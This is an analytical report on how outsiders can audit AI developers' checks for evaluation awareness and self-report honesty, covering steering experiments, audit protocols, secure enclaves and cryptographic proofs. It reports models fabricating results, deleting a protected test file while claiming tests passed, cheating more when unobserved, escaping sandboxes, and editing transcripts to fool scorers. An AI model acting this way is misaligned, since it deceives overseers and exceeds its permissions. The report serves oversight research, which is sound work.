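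The model showed no awareness in 83.0% of its turns, and another 9.4% were unclear. It showed some form of awareness in the other 7.6%. Anthropic classified this awareness as unverbalized in 6.5% of turns and verbalized in 0.8%, so the remaining 0.3% or so presumably showed both kinds.

In the same card's summary, Anthropic reports a much higher figure, with the model privately considering that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The two figures are compatible. The 6.5% is a share of turns, while the 29% is probably a share of conversations, since Anthropic also reports that 71.3% of conversations showed no unverbalized awareness. One flagged turn is enough to count a conversation. If each turn had an independent 6.5% chance of a flag, a five-turn conversation would have a 28.5% chance of at least one.

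Anthropic also counted whole investigations, which can contain several conversations, and found some unverbalized awareness in more than half. This may be partly because some investigations ended with a "debrief", an open discussion of the evaluation. The headline figure could therefore accurately have been 6.5%, 29% or "a majority".

For comparison, Anthropic ran the same check on 465 transcripts of its own staff's coding sessions. The check flagged seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%. If it made mistakes at that rate in the audits too, about one in 25 of the flags for unverbalized awareness would be wrong. Anthropic warns, however, that the false-alarm rate could be higher in real, higher-stakes situations, which most of the audits imitate.

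A probe that Anthropic built for the same purpose was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. For the card's four worked examples, Anthropic picked cases in which both tools gave a strong signal, so they show the method at its best. In one, a simulated user asked the model to arrange a purchase of weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and its written reasoning discussed nuclear proliferation but never mentioned a test. The verbalizer described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". This case closely resembles the office scenario.

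### What changed when Anthropic suppressed the awareness

Anthropic also used steering to check whether recognizing a test affected the model's behavior. It built three vectors, for recognizing a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed, and subtracted each from the activations of an early version of Mythos Preview during the audits. As a control, it subtracted vectors for irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station versus leaving it. It steered about as strongly as it could without garbling the output.

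Misaligned behavior increased moderately, and the model mentioned tests less often. Cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model increased the most. Effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with its awareness of being tested suppressed, the model behaved better than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

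An outsider with only chat access could not have learned this. The result suggests that some of the model's refusals depended on recognizing a test, but that most of its good behavior in these audits did not. It is weaker evidence about the released model, which Anthropic trained further and did not put through this experiment. The steering may also have removed only part of the model's awareness that it was being tested.

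### Self-reports that the activations seemed to contradict

In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and that its activations indicated it was aware of breaking the rules as it did so.

In September, Anthropic searched Mythos 5.1 more broadly for differences between what the model said and what its activations indicated. A Claude model with an NLA investigated transcripts one at a time, Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups. The card lists ten patterns, two of which directly concern self-reports.

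In one pattern, the model answered questions about its inner states while the NLA described the answers as rehearsed or scripted. That would be a reason to discount welfare interviews, but the card gives no example and doesn't report how often this occurred. Even a rehearsed answer can be true, as when a person gives a practiced account of their childhood. The verbalizer may also have been describing the style of the text, which does resemble a script, rather than how the model regarded it.

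The other pattern was fabrication. In the card's example, the model claimed to have run the browser-game simulation when it hadn't. The log was enough to refute that claim, but it couldn't show whether the model had made an honest mistake. The NLA descriptions of that passage included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment", which suggests that the model represented its claim as false while making it, and so was closer to lying than to making a mistake.

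In another example, a simulated user grew dependent on the model over many months. The model handled this well and kept steering the user toward friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, yet the NLA described the exchange as "a reward-model scoring example". Much later, the model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the situation was a roleplay. That supports the NLA reading, but it doesn't show that the model had the suspicion from the start.

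The November card for Mythos 5.2 added a numerical score. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored evaluation awareness from 1 to 10, according to cheema. A score from 2 to 5 means that the evidence of awareness was weak, or that awareness was present but unconnected to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more means that the interpretability readings link awareness to a concrete choice. Anthropic published the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, which was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. A transcript scores below 6 if the model silently noticed the test but behaved as it would have anyway, so the 43% doesn't measure how often Mythos 5.2 noticed.

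The card leaves largely open how awareness of being tested changes the model's behavior, but an outsider soon supplied a small piece of evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an easy way to cheat, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. This is only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But Fable 5.2's drop is large enough that it is hard to attribute to chance, and it suggests that tests can substantially understate how often the newer model cheats.

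OpenAI's main published measure for GPT-6 Astra counts "verbalized metagaming", meaning that the model reasons in its chain of thought about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. The measure covers only text, so it can't detect a suspicion that the model never writes down. Six days after publishing the model's card, OpenAI revised the section to make this limit more prominent and removed a chart that compared models. Separately, Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast.

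A regulator can't reliably rank the models by comparing 29%, 41.1% and 43%. The first is probably the share of conversations with at least one flagged turn, the second comes from another organization's tests, and the third counts awareness only when a judge linked it to a choice.

### How a developer's choices shape the result

The most important choice is which transcripts to examine. For the ten patterns in Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used transcripts that its behavioral monitoring had already flagged as concerning. That is a sensible way to look for problems, but it can't show how often the patterns occur. It also tends to miss the cases that matter here, such as the office transcript, where nothing in the behavior looks concerning.

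The same card shows that Anthropic can sample at random. To look for deliberate underperformance on dangerous-capability tests, it drew 300 random transcripts from Mythos 5.1 and 500 from a version of it without safety training. A grader model reviewed only the text and found almost nothing unusual. No technical obstacle prevents Anthropic from also reading activations in a random sample.

Selection also affected the study of Mythos Preview's training. According to *Section 4b*, a set of outside notes on the card, an automated system flagged training transcripts in which certain features were in the top 1% of their usual range, then grouped and filtered them. Such a system can't flag transcripts based on a feature that its tools fail to separate out.

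The results also depend on which snapshot, or saved version of the model, the laboratory analyzes. All the activations in the Mythos 5.1 analysis came from an early snapshot. Anthropic says the most severe incidents with Mythos Preview all involved earlier versions, which predated some of its most effective training. If so, snapshots of one model can behave very differently, and results from an early snapshot, good or bad, may not hold after later training.

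Choices about tools and layers are harder for an outsider to notice. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same collection of notes, describes a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features, which Anthropic trained on one layer of one snapshot of Mythos Preview. In one training episode, this tool and the verbalizer gave different results. The model had instructions not to modify any test files. It deleted one that its changes had broken and did not mention this when it reported that all its target tests passed. On about 10% of the tokens, the verbalizer described thoughts about a grader. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspected that the sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned a grader feature. That may well be right, but Anthropic chose which tool to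 trust after seeing the results, and a laboratory that does this could favor whichever tool gives the more convenient answer.

Claude models also did much of the judging. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded bad behavior 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that the transcript came from Claude, a difference too small to change most verdicts. A larger concern is that related models may share blind spots, which this comparison wouldn't reveal.

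Finally, the developer decides what to publish. The Mythos 5.1 card gives examples of two of the ten patterns and no counts for any of them. Anthropic concludes that none of the ten indicates a significant misalignment concern, but a reader can't tell whether the transcripts for the other eight would support that conclusion.

### How to audit a laboratory's check

An outsider does not need the weights for any of this. The laboratory can keep running the check, as long as someone else controls the choices that decide its outcome. An audit of the denial in the office scenario could work as follows.

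1. Fix the protocol before anyone sees a result. It should name the question that the model will answer, the layers and tokens, the version of the tool, the judge, the threshold for a flag, and the unit of counting. It should also say what happens when two tools disagree. A third party keeps a dated copy.

2. Identify the snapshot and keep it. The laboratory publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short string that would change if anyone altered a single weight. It keeps that snapshot for an agreed period. Anyone with the weights and the exact text of a transcript can recompute the activations later, but without the weights this is impossible.

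3. Let the auditor choose the transcripts. The laboratory commits to a complete numbered list, and only then does the auditor draw random numbers. Alternatively, the auditor writes new scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests came close to this second arrangement. The institute ran the tests itself and published what it had seen, so Anthropic could not choose the cases for its own later assessment, which appeared alongside an independent report.

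4. Mix in planted models. Someone outside the team that runs the check trains copies of the model to recognize a secret sign of a test, behave well, and deny having noticed anything. The team receives their transcripts mixed with the real ones, without labels. The share of planted cases that it flags is an estimate of the catch rate.

5. Repeat the work. A second team applies the written protocol to the same activations, because an NLA can describe one activation differently each time. The auditor also has the laboratory rerun some scenarios from the beginning, since the model's own behavior varies.

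6. Release the raw outputs to the auditor. These include every description, score and verdict, for unflagged transcripts as well as flagged ones.

The last step guards against wrongly dismissing flags. When peralice first read the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's account of its work was so plausible that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look at the code showed that the model had misdescribed its solution. A reviewer who had only the model's summary would have overruled a correct flag.

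Planted models are the only item on this list that measures how often the check misses something, and the hardest to get right. Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that a planted habit may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. A planted habit may also be very hard to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents an NLA, and the agents had great difficulty finding the hidden motive. If a check catches few of the planted models, a clean result from the same check gives a regulator little assurance.

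The protocol guards better against selective reporting than against fraud. A fingerprint shows which file the laboratory committed to, but it doesn't show that this file produced the activations. A dishonest laboratory could run the check on a better-behaved model, or edit the results before handing them over. The auditor could send the same prompts to the public product and compare the answers, which would expose a crude substitution. Stronger proof would require attestation, a record of what the hardware ran, signed by the hardware itself.

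### What 300 clean reruns would show

Suppose the auditor has the laboratory do 300 reruns, each of a scenario chosen at random from a pool. After each run, the model reports whether it noticed it was being tested, and the check compares its answer with the activations. The check finds no discrepancy in any run.

If the true discrepancy rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

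*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 300 runs, *p* is 0.99%, or approximately 3 divided by *n*. A discrepancy rate above about 1% would therefore have produced at least one discrepancy more than 95% of the time.

This bound applies only to discrepancies that the check can detect. If the check catches a share *r* of all discrepancies, the bound on the true rate is *p* divided by *r*.

| Clean reruns | Bound if the check catches everything | Bound if it catches half | Bound if it catches 15% |
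|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% | 63% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 20% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 6.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The auditor can estimate the catch rate *r* from the planted cases by using the same arithmetic in reverse. If the check catches all 10 planted cases, the rate could still be as low as 74%. To show that the rate is at least 95%, the check must catch 59 planted cases without a miss.

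The bound also applies only to the pool from which the auditor drew. A laboratory might have 100,000 transcripts and leave out 2,000 because they contain customer data or come from a discontinued product. A clean sample of 300 from the rest would limit the discrepancy rate there to about 1%, but if every omitted transcript contained a discrepancy, the overall rate could still be nearly 3%. For the same reason, a bound from staged office work does not apply to hacking exercises, and one from an early snapshot does not apply to the released model.

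Rerunning the same scenario also adds less information than the number of runs suggests. Ten scenarios with 30 runs each produce 300 results, but if a discrepancy depends mainly on the scenario, the auditor has effectively sampled only ten cases. Even if none of the ten shows a discrepancy, up to 26% of the scenarios in the pool they came from could still have one.

Even a perfectly candid model is unlikely to produce 300 clean runs, because the check sometimes raises false alarms. The NLA measure for Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 4% of ordinary coding transcripts. At that rate, an auditor should expect about 12 false alarms in 300 runs. The laboratory could raise the threshold until they disappear, but this would also lower the catch rate. Alternatively, people could investigate each flag and dismiss the false ones. The result would then depend on how readily they dismiss flags, so the protocol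 must also set rules for dismissing them.

### What outside reviewers have been able to see

Real reviews have been much looser than this. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) had access to the model through Anthropic's interface and received a small amount of additional information. It ran 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model did too well for METR to establish an upper limit on its abilities. For Mythos 5.1, the company gave METR far more information, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

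METR's text in the Mythos 5.2 card covers what it had observed by September 23. By the time the card came out in November, METR (2026) had also published a separate assessment, based on much more internal information, of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR refers readers to that assessment for its broader view. Mowshowitz cites the assessment's estimate, a speedup of about 1.9 times and possibly up to 3, in disputing Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of the company's risk thresholds.

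These reviews concerned the models' ability to do AI research, and METR did not set out to audit any activation-based check. In an investigation at OpenAI, reviewers did need to know what a model was doing internally. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a message board. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

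The agents had also looked into ways to edit their own transcripts, because they believed that a scorer would read them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful, small-scale edits, and it could not rule out better ones it had missed. Such edits would also be a problem for an activation-based check, because activations recomputed from an edited transcript describe how the model would process a text that it never saw. The laboratory would need to store the original text or activations somewhere the model can't reach.

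Henry notes that the words "activation" and "interpretability" don't appear in METR's 91 pages. Nobody could try reading the activations because the model was unavailable. Doing so might not have helped much, since, as Henry acknowledges, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with long, complex agent behavior.

At the other extreme, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, did a review that needed no access. It compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because those results depend on internal test setups, large computing budgets or settings that the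 public interface doesn't offer. It finds the same practice across the industry and credits Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors on some points.

Simula's most useful criticism is that the system card reported declines quietly, under a reassuring headline. One of these was the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. So publishing an outside result isn't enough if the developer also writes the summary that most people will read. Simula couldn't check whether any of the reported numbers were right, and a system card that left out an unfavorable result altogether would have passed its review.

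| Review | What the reviewers had | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Mythos 5 | Access through Anthropic's interface, a little extra information | Its tasks were too easy to set an upper limit |
| METR on Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days with visible reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview | Most of the evidence came from Anthropic |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, according to Henry | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts | Nobody could query the main model |
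| Simula on system cards | Published documents | It could not test the models or see unpublished results |

Developers base larger conclusions on their own checks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk from its models is acceptable, partly because the company's alignment assessment makes severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment unlikely. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. The Mythos 5.1 card explains that the company had raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Those incidents occurred outside the laboratory's planned checks, which is a reason for outsiders to test how much the checks miss.

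### Payment, editing and confidentiality

METR reviewed Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 under unpaid agreements, and Anthropic could edit each summary before METR approved it. METR discloses this at the top of each summary, which is good practice.

Refusing payment removes one reason to please the developer, but a reviewer that publishes an unwelcome conclusion may still lose access to the next model. For an organization whose work consists of evaluating frontier models, that could be a greater loss than a fee. A reviewer that refuses payment also has to find funding elsewhere, which limits how many people it can assign to a ten-day review. A regulator could reduce both problems by appointing the auditor and charging the developer.

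The effect of Anthropic's right to edit is harder to assess from outside. Anthropic may have corrected factual errors and removed trade secrets, or it may have softened criticism, and readers couldn't tell which from the final text. METR was willing to sign that text but might have worded it differently. Publishing the reviewer's draft, with confidential passages blacked out, would let readers compare it with the final text.

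Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that its employees may share confidential information. Wider access to transcripts makes it harder for a company to present an incident as isolated. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it, so Anthropic could let it lapse while questions remain open.

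A reviewer with access to confidential material can reach better-informed conclusions but may be unable to publish the reasons for them, which makes the published review harder to check. An audit contract could limit this problem by listing in advance what the auditor must keep secret, such as weights and details of the architecture, and by guaranteeing the auditor's right to publish error rates, failed reruns and a list of every request the laboratory refused.

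## What does a secure enclave prove, and what have the pilots done?

Attestation makes it harder for a developer to commit to one set of weights and then run the check on a better-behaved model. The secure enclaves that provide it also let an evaluator run its questions on the developer's weights without the evaluator seeing the weights or the developer seeing the questions.

### How a test runs inside an enclave

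The owner of an ordinary cloud computer can read whatever a customer processes on it, and can also run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave guards against both. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.

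A test then goes roughly as follows.

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator prepares the prompts and the code that handles the answers. They can exchange fake versions first, to make sure that their code fits together.
2. One of them starts the enclave, usually at a cloud company, and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
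3. Each party asks for an attestation. As the software loads, the machine computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of every layer, from the firmware to the application, and the chip signs the results. Each request contains a fresh random number, so nobody can answer it with an old attestation.
4. Each party compares the fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to. If they match, it encrypts its material with a public key included in the attestation and sends it in. Only that enclave can decrypt it.
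5. Each party reviews and approves the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The test runs, the enclave sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients, and it shuts down.

A matching fingerprint is only useful if the parties know what the software does. Ideally, its source code is public and anyone who builds it gets the same file, and so the same fingerprint. Without this, an evaluator knows that the enclave is running some fixed program but not which one. The program must also have no way to leak data or be changed after the chip signs the attestation. Remote logins, for example, would let an administrator change it.

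Reviewing the other party's code is awkward because it may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out parts of its code, as long as a tool confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions that can't send anything out, such as one that adds two lists of numbers. The evaluator can then approve code without reading all of it.

The attestation in step 3 covers the software but not the weights, which arrive later as data. To tie a result to a particular model, the approved software has to compute a fingerprint of the weights and include it in a signed record.

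### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, first tried the procedure with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the pilot, which used no real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, replaced the institute's confidential questions. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models.

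The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the material, running the model and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest agreeing on the computation and approving it. The purpose was to find out whether two organizations could work together this way. The five questions to GPT-2 could not reveal anything about a frontier model.

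In the pilot, the outside researcher could also see GPT-2's entire architecture, which a company would want to keep hidden for its own models.

### Attestable Audits and its overhead

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that ties a test result to a particular set of weights. The enclave computes fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data, and signs them together with the result. It publishes the signed record in a public log, where anyone can check which model got which score without seeing the weights or the questions.

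The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarization and toxic conversations. These enclaves had little memory and could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs language models. They therefore used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and stored each weight in 4 bits.

They reported the following costs and speeds.

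| Setup | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit model in an enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| 4-bit model without an enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| 4-bit model without an enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 |
| 16-bit model on a GPU, without an enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%. Running the model in it cost 2.2 times as much as running it on the same number of cores without an enclave, because the enclave needed a larger machine. By the prices in the table, the prototype cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference. In their conclusion, Schnabl and colleagues give the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure is the ratio between the second and fourth rows, neither of which uses an enclave, so it measures only the cost of doing without a GPU.

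These figures are of little use for estimating the overhead of enclaves that include a GPU, such as the one in the 2024 pilot. For those, Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA measurements of less than 5%.

The shrunken 4-bit model in the enclave also scored lower than the 16-bit model on the GPU, answering 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly compared with 58.9%. The researchers attribute the difference to the lower precision and a shorter context. A signed score of 51.4% would be genuine, but it would describe the 4-bit model, not the original.

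### The Gemini pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. AVERI, a nonprofit that develops methods for auditing AI companies, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights are secret. It used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test, using its own prompts to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined supplied the software that managed the approvals.

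The enclave ran in Google's cloud on an Intel processor and a single H100. AVERI encrypted its prompts before sending them in, then decrypted and graded the model's answers itself. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale numerical results. The public learned that the method worked, but nobody published a safety score for the model.

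The pilot gave evaluators only prompts and responses. Trask and colleagues describe no access to activations, gradients or token probabilities. They list probing activations and steering among the tests that have required access to the weights, and note that this access goes mostly to people with close ties to a developer, such as its employees. The pilot was therefore a behavioral test with better confidentiality, and it could not have checked a self-report against the model's activations.

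That confidentiality is still useful. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the aim was to prevent benchmark contamination, in which a model has already seen the test questions. An enclave would keep the office scenario out of a later model's training data, but the evaluator would have to put the simulated office inside the enclave too, because the model couldn't use the internet.

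The pilot also used a small, fairly old model. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from 13 months before the announcement, and Google had described the model as the fastest and cheapest in its family. The model fit on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least 13 such chips just to store them. Trask and colleagues say their next goal is enclaves that span many machines. The team behind the 2024 pilot had warned that such clusters create a new risk, because the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about the model.

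| | 2024 pilot | Attestable Audits | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Were the weights secret? | No | No | Yes |
| Test material | Five rows of public biology data | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Secret prompts from MLCommons and Singapore |
| Cloud | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
| Main result | 28 minutes, mostly for approvals | 2.2 times the cost of the same model without an enclave | Both sides kept their secrets; no published score |

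### Does the public get the same model?

Even a perfect attestation covers only what happened inside the enclave. The public uses a copy of the model on the developer's servers, and the developer could have tested one set of weights and released another. Trask and colleagues do not describe comparing the weights in the 2026 pilot with those that Google's customers use. Google had little reason to substitute a different model when nobody planned to publish a score, but it would have more reason if a license depended on the result.

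Schnabl and colleagues also propose serving the public from enclaves. The enclave computes a fingerprint of the weights it has loaded, compares it with the audited model's fingerprint in the public log, and does not start if they differ. Every reply comes with a signed record linking the model, its audit result, the prompt and the response. Users could show this record to a regulator if an audited model behaved badly.

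Developers may want such a system for their own reasons. The security company Irregular and Anthropic published a design for this kind of service, partly because enclaves can protect weights from theft. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI's summary of a research meeting, notes that proving which version of a model is running would also help developers detect tampering by insiders. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to specific weights. But according to the same summary, current enclaves are typically impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

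An auditor can also check for a substitution by recomputing. The developer logs its model's prompts and replies, and the auditor later picks some at random and has those prompts rerun on the committed weights. The replies should match, but they may not even if the developer is honest, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which can change how the results are rounded. A small difference can change one word and then everything after it. At the FAR.AI workshop, researchers presented a prototype that deals with this problem.

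The fingerprints must match exactly, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the change to the weights matters. Schnabl and colleagues handle one common case, in which a developer compresses a model before testing it. An enclave compresses the model and signs a record linking the fingerprints of the original and compressed versions. The record proves that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike.

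A chatbot is more than its weights. The developer adds hidden instructions and filters, and may send some requests to another model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.1. To confirm that the product on sale is the one that was tested, a regulator needs a record of these parts too.

### Is the test any good?

Attestation shows that the agreed code ran, but the code may be a poor test. If the evaluator's grading program marks evasive answers as safe, the enclave will still sign the inflated score.

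Signed results can also mislead if a developer publishes only the best ones. MINT Research notes that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. If Meta had run those tests in enclaves, all 27 scores would have been genuine, but the highest alone would still have made the models look better than they were. A public log can prevent this only if it records every run.

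### Who has to be trusted?

Trask and colleagues argue that, with trustworthy software, the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat an enclave. That is reassuring when both companies are independent of the parties to the test. But in the 2026 pilot, Google owned the model, the cloud and the operating system inside the enclave, and its services signed and checked the attestation. Because Google controlled most of the system, its weights were well protected, but AVERI had weaker assurance that Google couldn't read its prompts.

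Trask and colleagues acknowledge two further gaps. They did not have time to rewrite Gemini's software to use only public components, so AVERI could not inspect all of it, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system and get the same fingerprint, because Google's build process uses private signing keys, although the source code is public and outsiders have validated the process. Code that nobody outside Google can inspect could in principle copy prompts or alter the model's answers. There is no sign that it did, but the pilot's design could not rule it out.

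A regulator could reduce this dependence on the developer by requiring that the enclave run in a cloud the developer doesn't own and that an independent service check the attestations. The 2024 pilot came closer to this arrangement, because Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestations for Anthropic and the UK institute. The remaining risk is that someone compromises the hardware or software.

Schnabl and colleagues cite several kinds of attack on enclaves. In a side-channel attack, someone infers secrets without reading the protected memory directly, for example from patterns in the encrypted data. Other attackers have used the surrounding system to interrupt the enclave at chosen moments, or tricked the processor into treating two addresses for the same place in memory as separate places. Chip makers can release updates against known attacks, and an evaluator can refuse to use an outdated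 chip because the attestation includes version numbers. Neither protects against an attack that nobody has reported yet. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026), Google's researchers expect people to keep discovering new side channels.

Mistakes in the surrounding software can matter as much as weaknesses in the chip. The security company Trail of Bits examined the enclaves in which Meta processes WhatsApp messages with AI. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), it reports 28 problems, eight of them severe enough that attackers might have bypassed the privacy protections. Another security company, CENSUS, tested the same combination of Google cloud, Intel processor and H100 as the Gemini pilot. It concludes in *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* that the basic protections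 work as intended but weaknesses remain.

For a regulator, the most damaging attack would be extracting a chip's signing key. Stealing prompts or weights harms their owner but leaves the test result valid, whereas someone with the signing key could forge an attestation for a test that never ran. The people best placed to extract the key are those with physical access to the chips, including the developer if it runs the enclave in its own data center. According to the FAR.AI summary, enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on hardware from several makers, so that a forger would have to break all of them. But the prompts and weights would then be on every maker's hardware, and a thief would have to break only one to steal them.

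### Proofs that don't rely on special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that lets someone check that a computation was done correctly without seeing its secret inputs. A developer could use one to prove that a particular reply came from a particular model while keeping the weights hidden. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, develops such proofs because a company might secretly answer its customers with a smaller, cheaper model. The checker relies on mathematics and doesn't have to trust a chip maker or cloud company.

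Proofs can also show that the public model is the same one that was tested. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a system in which the developer publishes a commitment to its weights before producing any proofs. The commitment works like a fingerprint, so if the developer later changes the weights, new proofs won't match it. If the proofs for replies to an evaluator and to the public match the same commitment, the same weights produced both sets of replies.

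The main obstacle has been how long proofs take to produce. *Sable* (2026) compares several systems by their time per weight per token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). An earlier system, zkLLM, took 30.2 picoseconds on a model with 13 billion weights, or about 0.4 seconds per token. Sable took 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds on a model with 32 billion weights, though on a faster chip and without hiding the weights. Anthropic's FlashProve, which does hide them, took 0.56 picoseconds, counting only the weights the model uses for a given token.

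At FlashProve's rate, a model that uses 20 billion weights per token would need about 11 milliseconds of proving time per token, or 11 seconds for a 1,000-token conversation. That is fast enough for spot checks. But a fully used chip like the H100 can do the underlying computation in very roughly a hundredth of that time, so proving every reply would still take far longer than generating it. The office scenario might run to 100,000 tokens, which would take at least 19 minutes to prove. The real time would be longer, because FlashProve's figure comes from texts of 1,024 tokens, and relating each token to all the earlier ones takes more work as a text grows. FlashProve-Next also needs about 32 bytes of storage per weight, or 32 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights.

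Some checks take less computation but give up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to every value in a computation and then reveals those along one path through the network, including the weights, so each check exposes a small part of the model. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion weights, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full zkLLM proof.

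None of these proofs keeps an evaluator's questions secret from the developer, because the developer has to run the model on the questions to produce the proof. An evaluator who wants to reuse a secret test would still need an enclave.

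## Can outsiders read activations without being able to take the model?

In the Gemini pilot, the model's activations were computed inside the enclave, but the evaluators received only its replies. An enclave could also run a probe or a steering experiment next to the weights and release only the result. Demand for this kind of access is growing. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon find it hard to verify safety claims about loss of control.

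### A design for controlled access

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes adding two layers of software to an enclave. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" lets evaluators analyze the model's internal computations without seeing the raw weights. A "governed egress pipeline" controls what leaves the enclave, which limits how much of the model anyone could extract.

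Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a very similar arrangement. Its interface lets an evaluator record activations, steer the model and compute gradients for the input text. It also offers expert-routing analysis, which shows which experts process each token. Experts are specialized sub-networks, and many large models send each token through only a few of them.

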